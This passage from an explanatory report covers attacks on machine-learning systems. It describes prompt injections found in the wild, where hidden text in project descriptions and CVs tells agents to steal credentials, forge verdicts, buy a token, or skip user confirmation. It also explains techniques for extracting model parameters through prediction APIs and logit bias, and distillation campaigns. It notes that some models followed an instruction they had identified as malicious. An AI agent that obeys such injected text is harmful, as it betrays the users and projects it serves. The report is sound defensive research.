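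In the end they counted 43 attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items, including 11 that the models had put in another category. The attacker tried to steal credentials in 19 of the attacks, to make the agent do some other job in 16, and to forge the agent's verdict in the remaining eight, for instance on whether a report had passed a check. One user of a small online game asked for a new command that would secretly award them a million points, knowing or hoping that an agent would write the code. In a separate search of project descriptions, Nakibly and Babo found one whose lead developer had hidden an instruction for visiting language models to buy a particular digital token.

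More than half of the 43 attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could only have learned by reading the project's configuration. Some attackers therefore did more than guess, although they still wrote ordinary sentences and did not optimise anything. It is less clear how many were criminals. A single account posted 11 of the 43 attacks in one day, all in its own projects, to make visiting agents endorse its work. Another six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use for tests.

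Nakibly and Babo then replayed the attacks offline on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When they removed the hidden comments first, no model carried out any. An offline replay leaves out the live agents' permissions and safeguards, so the 19% does not measure the success rate of the original attacks.

Across the wider web, most of this hidden text has little to do with theft. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found about 15,400 injected instructions, mainly by searching 1.2 billion web addresses. Only 13 sought to extract confidential data. Many more came from site owners trying to spoil the output of AI systems that collect their pages, or to forbid the collection. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing a sample of these instructions, small models obeyed in up to 8% of cases and larger ones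 less often. In six cases, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) also reported mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote a business, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

The rarity of serious attacks is a little puzzling, because hidden text is so cheap to post. If posting it costs one cent and a success brings in €250, an attacker breaks even when one attempt in 25,000 works. Google's explanation is that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably, which would have kept the success rate close to zero. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers use agents to automate their own work. Researchers may also have missed attacks by looking mainly at GitHub and the public web, which are easy to search. An agent that answers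 messages and pays bills would encounter most of its attackers in private email.

### Batches, delays and human review

Attackers also target decisions that are neither fast nor continuous. Job applicants have a reason to influence screening even if an employer collects applications for a month and screens them in one afternoon. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that people cannot see but software can read. They flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text added skills, experience and other keywords, often in tiny or white type, and contained no instructions to a model.

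Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident. They estimate that 14% of the CVs their detector flagged were false alarms, or about 280 of the 2,030. They found no missed cases in a sample of 100 CVs that had passed, but that sample is too small to rule out a fair number among nearly 200,000. The true share could be somewhat above or below 1%.

Either way, the practice goes back to at least 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, so the early cases were presumably aimed at older keyword software. Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants can neither query the system nor observe how it works, in which case they could hardly have located a decision boundary. In the profit formula, n may be as low as one for each employer, but c is almost zero and v is the value of a job, so an attempt is attractive even if it seldom works.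 Fear of getting caught may matter more than c. In the longer-running of the two collections, the share of flagged CVs fell from about 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, and the researchers suspect that applicants had become more cautious.

Slow or hidden feedback hinders attackers who need to experiment far more than those who don't. The seven payments that locate the toy model's boundary could take a few minutes if the bank answers at once. If each answer took a week, the search would last seven weeks, and the bank might retrain the model before it ended. Inconsistent answers are an even greater obstacle. When Facebook responds differently to identical posts, a spammer who relies on halving may discard the half that contains the boundary and never find it. These obstacles don't affect a job applicant who adds white text to a CV without testing whether it works.

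Human review reduces the attacker's gain even when reviewers see only a few cases. Suppose the bank still declines payments that score 75 or more, but also has an investigator check those scoring between 60 and 75 before the goods leave the shop. If the card has been used for one other payment in the past hour, the largest foreign payment that escapes both the block and the investigator falls from about €560 to about €420. This cuts the fraudster's v by a quarter, leaving less money to cover the price of the card. The bank can widen the range of scores it reviews only so far, because it has to pay the investigators and the checks will annoy some honest customers.

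The equivalent for agents is to ask the user before doing anything expensive or hard to undo. This protects users only if they read what they approve, and it gives attackers a reason to remove the confirmation step. One of the project descriptions that Nakibly and Babo classed as attacks contained hidden instructions for coding agents to download and run an entire training job without asking the user to confirm.

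## Why answers to ordinary queries can reveal a model's parameters

A model uses the same parameters for every input, so each answer gives an attacker an equation in which those parameters are the unknowns. With enough equations, the attacker may be able to solve for them. The number of queries needed depends on how much each answer reveals about the others. Copying a service that looks up its answers in a table of a million unrelated entries would take a million queries, but three queries may be enough to recover the parameters of a service that computes a million answers from three parameters.

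### Three queries for three parameters

Take a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, that computes

z = 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1

and turns z into a confidence score p in the same way as the toy fraud model, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This kind of model is called a logistic regression. The attacker knows the form of the model but not the weights, 0.8 and −0.5, or the intercept, −1. Running the formula backwards turns any score into z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which statisticians call the log-odds. Three queries are then enough.

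| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score | Log-odds | What the log-odds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | Intercept |
| (1, 0) | 0.450 | −0.2 | Intercept + first weight |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | Intercept + second weight |

Subtracting the first row from the other two gives 0.8 and −0.5. A model with 1,000 features would need 1,001 queries.

A merchant who saw exact scores from the toy fraud model and knew each card's history could find the model's four parameters with four payments. A fraudster doesn't know the histories, so each new card adds an unknown as well as an equation, and there are always more unknowns than equations.

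Rounding the scores is an obvious defence. If the model returns 0.27, 0.45 and 0.18, the same calculation gives weights of about 0.79 and −0.52 and an intercept of −0.99. A copy with those parameters would disagree with the original only on inputs close to the decision boundary.

An attacker can remove even these errors by sending more queries, because a rounded score changes at an exact point. With x₂ at 0, the score rises from 0.27 to 0.28 where p is 0.275, and from 0.44 to 0.45 where p is 0.445. The attacker can find both points by repeatedly halving a range, as the fraudster did with the bank's limit. They lie at x₁ = 0.038 and x₁ = 0.974, where the log-odds are −0.969 and −0.221. The log-odds rise by 0.748 over a distance of 0.936, which gives a weight of 0.80. Locating each point to within 0.001 takes about ten queries, so the attacker needs about 20 queries instead of the two that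 would be enough without rounding.

### When the model returns only labels

A service can also withhold the scores. Suppose the model answers "yes" when p is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise. All three queries in the table then return "no", so the attacker learns very little from them.

The attacker has to look for the decision boundary instead. The model returns "no" at (0, 0) and "yes" at (2, 0), so the boundary crosses the first axis somewhere in between. Each further label halves the range, and after ten queries the attacker knows that the crossing is within about 0.002 of 1.25. The same search along the second axis finds a crossing at −2. Writing w₁ and w₂ for the weights and b for the intercept, the two points give

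1.25w₁ + b = 0

−2w₂ + b = 0

These two equations have three unknowns. Setting b to −1 gives the true weights, 0.8 and −0.5, but setting it to −2 gives 1.6 and −1. Both return the same label for every input, so the attacker has recovered the parameters only up to scale and cannot narrow them further with more queries.

The two versions have the same boundary, so either one works for somebody who wants to evade the model. They differ in confidence, though, which is a problem for a thief who wants to sell scores. At (0, 0), one gives a score of 0.27 and the other 0.12.

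The attack is also slower when the model returns only labels, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a score with three decimal places can carry about ten.

### Amazon and BigML in 2016

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that attacks like these worked on commercial services. Amazon and BigML let customers upload data, train a model on it and query the model. The researchers extracted only models they had trained themselves, on public data in their own accounts, but they did so through the same prediction interfaces that real customers used.

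| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Each copy agreed with its target on every input tested, and waiting for replies took up most of the time. BigML's minimum price was between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the customer's subscription, so even the longest attack would have cost about $20 at the higher rate.

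Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees because a tree's score isn't a formula in the input. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a payment exceeds €300, and gives an answer that depends on the path taken. The score at the end of a path reflects how often the tree was right about the training records that followed the same path. Different paths usually end in different scores, so the score identifies the path. Suppose an attacker raises the amount of a payment and the score for fraud jumps from 0.04 to 0.31 at €300. The attacker has found one of the tree's tests, even though the label is "genuine" on both sides of the jump.

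BigML also accepted incomplete queries, which made the attack easier. When the tree tests a feature that is missing from the query, evaluation stops there and the service's reply reveals the threshold directly (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, *TrEEStealer*, 2026).

Tramèr and colleagues then tested attacks without confidence scores. Their copies still matched the targets on more than 99% of possible inputs for several types of model, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. With a hundredfold increase, copying the digits model would have taken 65,000 queries instead of 650, or just under two hours at Amazon's speed. Withholding scores was therefore a weak defence for models this small, unless the service also charged more or limited the number of queries.

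Decision trees seem better protected when a service returns only labels and refuses incomplete queries. Sander and colleagues found that existing query attacks often performed poorly or failed under these conditions. Their own attack monitors the server's processor to see which way the tree branches, which requires control of the machine's operating system, far more access than a customer has. Trees are common in credit scoring, medicine and network security, so many models used for decisions about money or safety can be copied through queries only when the service returns more than labels or accepts incomplete queries.

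### What an explanation gives away

Some services return an explanation with each decision, and the explanation can reveal much more about the parameters than the score does. One kind of explanation is the model's gradient. For a purely linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single query reveals them all.

The logistic model needs one more step because each entry in its gradient is a weight multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the score. At (0, 0) the score is 0.269 and the gradient is (0.157, −0.098). Dividing the gradient by 0.269 × 0.731 gives the weights, 0.80 and −0.50, and the log-odds of the score give the intercept. This one query replaces three, and with 1,000 features it would replace 1,001.

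*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which deal with model extraction. In one of them, Milli and colleagues copied a classifier of handwritten digits. Their copy needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy when the queries returned gradients, and 1,000 when they returned labels.

Another common kind of explanation, the counterfactual, describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. A rejected borrower might learn that the bank would have approved the loan with €200 more income a month. This helps the borrower, but it also gives an attacker a point next to the decision boundary, which would otherwise have taken a series of queries to find. Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to build a copy of a model trained on census records. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

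Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. In one study, pixel-by-pixel explanations of images gave the attacker no useful help. Turning explanations off isn't a complete defence, since an attacker can approximate them from the model's ordinary answers. Distorting them may also achieve little. In another study, simple distortions changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

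### Recovering small neural networks exactly

An attacker cannot run a neural network's formula backwards as easily, because the network passes its input through several layers. But many networks are built from a simple unit called a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the result on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. Such a network is linear except where a unit switches on or off. For example, a network with one input and one unit might compute

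f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 1)

The output stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5, then rises by 6 for every unit of x. An attacker who can see the outputs finds a kink at 0.5, which reveals the ratio between the unit's weight and its intercept. The change in slope reveals the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, 2 × 3. The attacker can't tell this from 1 × 6, which would give the same outputs.

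When a model has many inputs, the attacker measures how the slope changes in each input direction at a kink, which gives the ratios between the unit's weights. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and start on the second.

A kink doesn't show which side of it the unit is active on. The expression 3 × max(0, 1 − 2x) also has a kink at 0.5 where the slope increases by 6, and in a network with many units the attacker sees only the increase. Trying every combination of sides takes 65,536 attempts for a layer of 16 units, and the number doubles with each extra unit. Researchers call this problem sign recovery, and much of their work since 2020 has gone into it.

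In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues trace the theory to 1994, when Fefferman proved that the outputs of one kind of network determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial rearrangements. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used about three million queries and less than an hour of computation, but in practice their method failed beyond the third layer. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered the signs of the weights in a network with 1.2 million parameters. They assumed that the attacker already had the weights without their signs, but no method at the time could recover these for the deeper layers.

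Liu and colleagues carried out the whole attack on networks with eight layers of eight units. On 73% of possible inputs, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 0.04%. The larger of these networks had about 25,000 parameters, a quarter as many as the 2020 network, so the progress was in depth rather than size.

All these attacks require the attacker to know the architecture, be able to send any input, and see the network's raw outputs to many decimal places. Customers of commercial services rarely have this knowledge and access.

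#### Labels only

Later attacks do not need raw outputs. The attacker cannot measure slopes without them, but can use the decision boundary instead. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a unit switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, follows the boundary until it bends, and measures its direction on both sides. Enough bends caused by the same unit reveal that unit's weights, again without the sign.

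Chen and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2024, but the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), which appeared at a major cryptography conference in 2025, described a method whose running time grows much more slowly with the size of the network.

The 2025 result was limited in practice. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out that the 2025 attack's creators tested the sign-finding step on trained networks only by looking at the networks' internal values, which a real attacker could not do. They later ran the complete attack from labels alone, but on an artificial network with three layers of 32 units, whose weights they had chosen in a way that made the signs easier to find.

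Ito and colleagues found a way to get the signs from bends the attacker has already collected, without further queries. In September 2026 they reported the first complete label-only attack on trained networks with several layers. Their four targets classified small pictures of digits or clothes and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, with about 14,000 parameters each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but these figures don't directly measure agreement on real pictures.

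The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six. The smaller attack would cost about $2.6 million at $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the minimum Google charged for predictions in 2016. Sending its queries one at a time would take 17 years at Amazon's 2016 speed. A laptop could train a similar network in minutes, so the attack makes no commercial sense. Its importance is theoretical, since it shows that labels alone can reveal nearly everything about a network.

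A unit that is on for every input never causes a bend, so the basic method misses it. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same three researchers proposed a way to recover such units from the following layer, but the trained networks in their 2026 experiments contained none.

Other work has begun to relax the remaining conditions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists several attacks from 2026 on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Some of these attacks need only labels, but they work only on networks that average neighbouring values. If the network keeps the largest value instead, the known attacks need raw outputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers the case where the attacker doesn't know the network's design.

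### The last layer of a language model

These methods don't work on large language models. A prompt consists of whole tokens, so an attacker can't change it by a thousandth to look for a kink. Language models are also much larger and contain components that the attacks can't handle. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore started with the last layer instead of the first. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (March 2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently reported the same weakness.

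To choose its next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden width, often a few thousand. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The model converts these scores into probabilities. A vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, and because the model computes all their scores from a few thousand numbers, the scores cannot all vary independently.

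In a model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, the last layer might turn a hidden state (a, b) into token scores of a, b, a + b and 2a − b. One prompt produces the scores 3, 1, 4, 5 and another produces 1, 2, 3, 0. The attacker doesn't know a or b for either prompt, but the scores for any further prompt will be a weighted sum of these two lists. A third prompt might produce 4, 3, 7, 5, which is their sum, and a fourth 2, −1, 1, 5, which is their difference. The attacker collects lists until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Here that takes two lists, so the hidden width is 2. The scores lie in a space whose dimension equals the hidden width.

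The two lists also reveal the last layer, in a scrambled form. Set side by side, they give each token a pair of numbers.

| Token | Collected scores | True weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 2, −1 |

In both columns, the third pair is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. The collected scores are a linear transformation of the true weights. The attacker cannot undo this transformation from the answers, because a model that transformed its hidden state and reversed the change in its last layer would produce the same scores.

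Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact mixture of others. Both teams therefore used singular value decomposition, which ranks the independent directions in a set of data by how much they contribute, and looked for a sudden drop in contribution. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, they found it at 757 because the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

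#### Getting the scores from OpenAI

No commercial API returned every token's score. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, an amount to add to the score of any token they chose, which is useful for making a model avoid a word.

Together, the two features let an attacker work out how a token's score compares with that of the token the model would normally choose. Suppose the attacker adds 20 to the score of a rare token, which lifts it into the top five, and its log-probability is then 12 higher than that of the normal choice. Without the bias, the rare token's score must be 8 lower than that of the normal choice. One query can measure four tokens this way, and the attacker repeats the process until the list of scores is long enough.

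With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

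OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage, then checked the results with OpenAI and deleted the data.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their measurements gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would make the estimate too high. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. This parameter estimate relies on two guesses as well as a measurement, and they acknowledged that the total could be much higher if the model used only some of its parameters at a time.

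The last layer is a small part of a language model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach the one before it. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model, but that customers could use the same technique to check whether a provider had quietly changed the model it was serving.

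### What language model APIs reveal now

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have stopped it, because a customer who can set a logit bias can use binary search to find the smallest bias that makes the model pick a given token, then calculate the token's score from that bias. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

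Removing the logit bias is more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full scores without it, but removing it also deprives honest customers of a useful control. Providers can also add noise to the scores, but too much noise makes the model less useful. Carlini and colleagues suggested adding false dimensions to the last layer so that the model appears wider than it is.

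Providers introduced the restrictions unevenly. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (June 2025) still described OpenAI's API as offering a logit bias and the log-probability of the likeliest token. By July 2026, most commercial providers had removed the logit bias and returned at most the log-probability of the token the model had produced, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some return more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 164 of 710 working connections tested on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from many providers, returned log-probabilities for between five and 20 tokens at a time. However, many models on OpenRouter are open, so their widths are already public.

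Ellis and colleagues estimated a model's hidden width from answers that each included only one log-probability. They used prompts, such as jumbles of symbols from different scripts, that make the model's next token close to random. They sent each prompt up to a million times to collect log-probabilities for many different tokens. They kept the tokens that had appeared after most of the prompts and estimated the hidden width from how their log-probabilities varied. They estimated the number of layers from how long the model took to respond to long prompts, since this time grows with both the width and the number of layers.

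On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average, though it was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. Estimates of the number of layers and the total number of parameters were off by about 50% for models with more than 3 billion parameters, and often by more than 100% for smaller ones.

A typical attack used 400 billion tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, finding an approximate width would cost $400,000, whereas Carlini and colleagues found exact widths in 2024 for $800 or less. The leak remains, but the restrictions have made it so expensive to exploit that few attackers would bother. Ellis and colleagues also ran the models themselves, so it is unclear how well the timing method would work on a busy commercial service, where response times depend on hardware and traffic that the attacker can't see.

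Another recent method needs only text. Ellis and colleagues describe work by Li (2026), who asked models obscure factual questions that they could answer only from memory. Larger models can store more facts, so Li used the scores of open models of known size to estimate the size of closed ones. This gives an approximate number of parameters but not their values.

No published query attack has recovered the full parameters of a frontier language model. Ellis and colleagues list attacks on commercial language models, none of which recovered more than the last layer.

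The number of answers an attacker can collect is not the main obstacle to recovering a model's parameters. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and stores each in 8 bits, or 800 billion bits in total. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so a 2,000-token answer can carry at most about 34,000. By this count, about 24 million answers could hold enough information to specify every parameter. That is about 1.5 times the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies.

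Real answers carry much less information, since most tokens are predictable from the ones before and different answers repeat much of the same information. Even with far more answers, nobody knows how to solve the equations that relate them to the parameters through dozens of non-linear layers. A company that only wants the model's abilities can avoid the problem by training its own model on the answers.

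## Copying a language model's abilities from its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised the name in 2015. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less. Distillation becomes adversarial when the teacher's owner forbids it.

### From a list of tasks to a trained student

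A company might have a model that writes short programs well but can rarely fix a bug in a large one, while a rival sells access to a model that is better at fixing such bugs.

The company first chooses tasks, for example 20,000 bug reports from public software projects, along with automatic tests that show whether a repair works. The student will mostly learn what the tasks cover, so if none involves databases, it will probably stay bad at fixing database bugs. The company can also ask the teacher to write new tasks.

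The company then sends each task to the teacher and saves the answer. If the teacher repairs 70% of the bugs, the company uses the tests to identify the 14,000 working repairs and discards the rest. The training data is better than the teacher's average answer, but it contains too few of the hardest bugs.

In the third step, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. Let p(yₜ) be the probability that the student gives to the token at position t of the teacher's answer, having seen the task and all the earlier tokens. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

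loss = −[ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂) + … + ln p(yₙ)]

A token adds 2.3 to the loss when the student gives it a probability of 0.1, and 0.7 once training raises that probability to 0.5.

Finally, the company tests the student on bugs that were not in the training data and compares its score with its score before training. A student that had only memorised 14,000 repairs would score no higher than before.

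The teacher's parameters don't appear in the formula. The company needs only the teacher's text, because it calculates gradients only for the student, whose parameters it has. The student can have a different size and architecture from the teacher. However, it resembles the teacher only on tasks like those in the training data, so it doesn't suit anyone who needs a faithful copy.

The company can also buy grades instead of answers. For example, the student attempts a task four times, and the teacher scores the attempts 2, 5, 5 and 8. The average is 5, so training makes the last attempt more likely and the first less likely. Grades help the student with the mistakes it actually makes, but they take many queries: grading eight attempts at each of 20,000 tasks takes 160,000 queries.

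Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found real cases of this copying (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

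### What transfers

A model's style is easy to copy, which made some early results look better than they were. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the answers often rated the small models' as highly as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the small models had closed little of the gap on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. They wrote confidently and fluently but were no more reliable about facts. A model trained this way can't learn a fact that never appears in the answers, and covering all of ChatGPT's knowledge would take an enormous number of queries.

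Narrow skills transfer better, particularly if the student model already has the knowledge they depend on. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Its score on 30 competition mathematics problems rose from 27% to 50%. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model probably knew most of it already and learned from them to work through problems at length. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the success of copying also depends on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power it has for training.

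Long tasks are harder to learn by imitation because errors accumulate. A student model that takes the right step 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in only 36% of attempts. The teacher's answers mostly show what to do after a correct step, so they give the student little help after it makes a mistake of its own. Developers therefore usually add reinforcement learning so that the student can learn to recover from its errors.

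AI companies warn that a student may acquire a dangerous skill without the teacher's safeguards. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), who work for CTGT, a company that sells AI to the finance industry, provide some indirect evidence in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They trained American open models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, and the students improved at financial reasoning. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions, but the students stayed at the level of the American model they started from. The teacher presumably had few occasions to censor anything in the financial examples.

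Censorship differs from refusing to help with a weapon, but the same reasoning applies to both. If the training data contains no refusals, the student model has none to imitate, so its safeguards depend on its own developer.

### Why copiers want the reasoning

The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives a student model very little to imitate. A reasoning trace might run to thousands of tokens and include a failed approach, the point where the model detected the failure, and a check of the final result. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown Foundation researcher who analysed more than 60 Chinese military papers on distillation, told Reuters that it is comparatively easy to get a model to produce the right output. He considers teaching the reasoning behind that output much harder, according to TechRadar.

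OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning but hides the full traces. It tested how much protection this gives in an experiment for *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which it published on 20 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the set-up in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI gave programming and defensive security tasks to a teacher model as capable as its GPT-6 Astra model. It then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries and the other on the full traces. Both students also received a little reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them before and after this stage on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and on SEC-bench Pro, another security test.

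| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full traces were clearly better training data than the summaries. The student trained on them also learned skills beyond the original tasks, since the teacher had worked on defence and ExploitBench measures attack. Reinforcement learning made up for much of the difference on SEC-bench Pro, where the student trained on summaries rose from almost nothing to 80% of the other student's final score. On ExploitBench, however, the gap between the two students grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points.

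These scores come from tests that let each student use about 520,000 tokens. When OpenAI cut the limit to about 16,000, the order on ExploitBench reversed: the student trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at a length that no longer fit within the limit. OpenAI plans to repeat the comparison with other students and training procedures.

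A copier can also learn a good deal without seeing a model's hidden reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small open models on the actions of a teacher model. Training on one open teacher's actions raised the success rate of a student with 4 billion parameters from 7% to 18% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. When trained on the visible outputs and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the same student reached 48%. It also improved from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs.

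The hidden traces might have raised these scores further. The student also started from a very low level, so a company whose model already solves half the tasks should expect a smaller gain. Still, a summary detailed enough to help a customer also appears to help with training.

### The campaigns that companies have disclosed

The 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

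| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use by agents |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence. It had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched details of other requests to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax switched to Anthropic's newest model within 24 hours, which suggests that it had an automated system for collecting answers that it could easily redirect to another model.

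In a letter in June 2026, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million queries to Alibaba, more than to the other three companies combined.

OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. According to TechInformed, it began investigating with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models. That month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces.

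*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes a later case in more detail. The attackers manipulated the models into reproducing hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or breaching a database. OpenAI first noticed them on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, or about four each, which would hardly stand out in any single account. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, it had found 15,000 suspicious users.

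OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons.

The campaigns do not seem to have discouraged others. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have made GPT-6 Astra their main target for distillation since its release in September 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*.

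Nearly all these figures come from companies accusing their competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the accusers' logs. The figures also count prompts or exchanges, not useful training examples. OpenAI's 16,000 prompts were attempts, many of which may have failed. But each company sees only the campaigns it detects on its own service, so the true totals could be much higher.

### The dates in the American advisory

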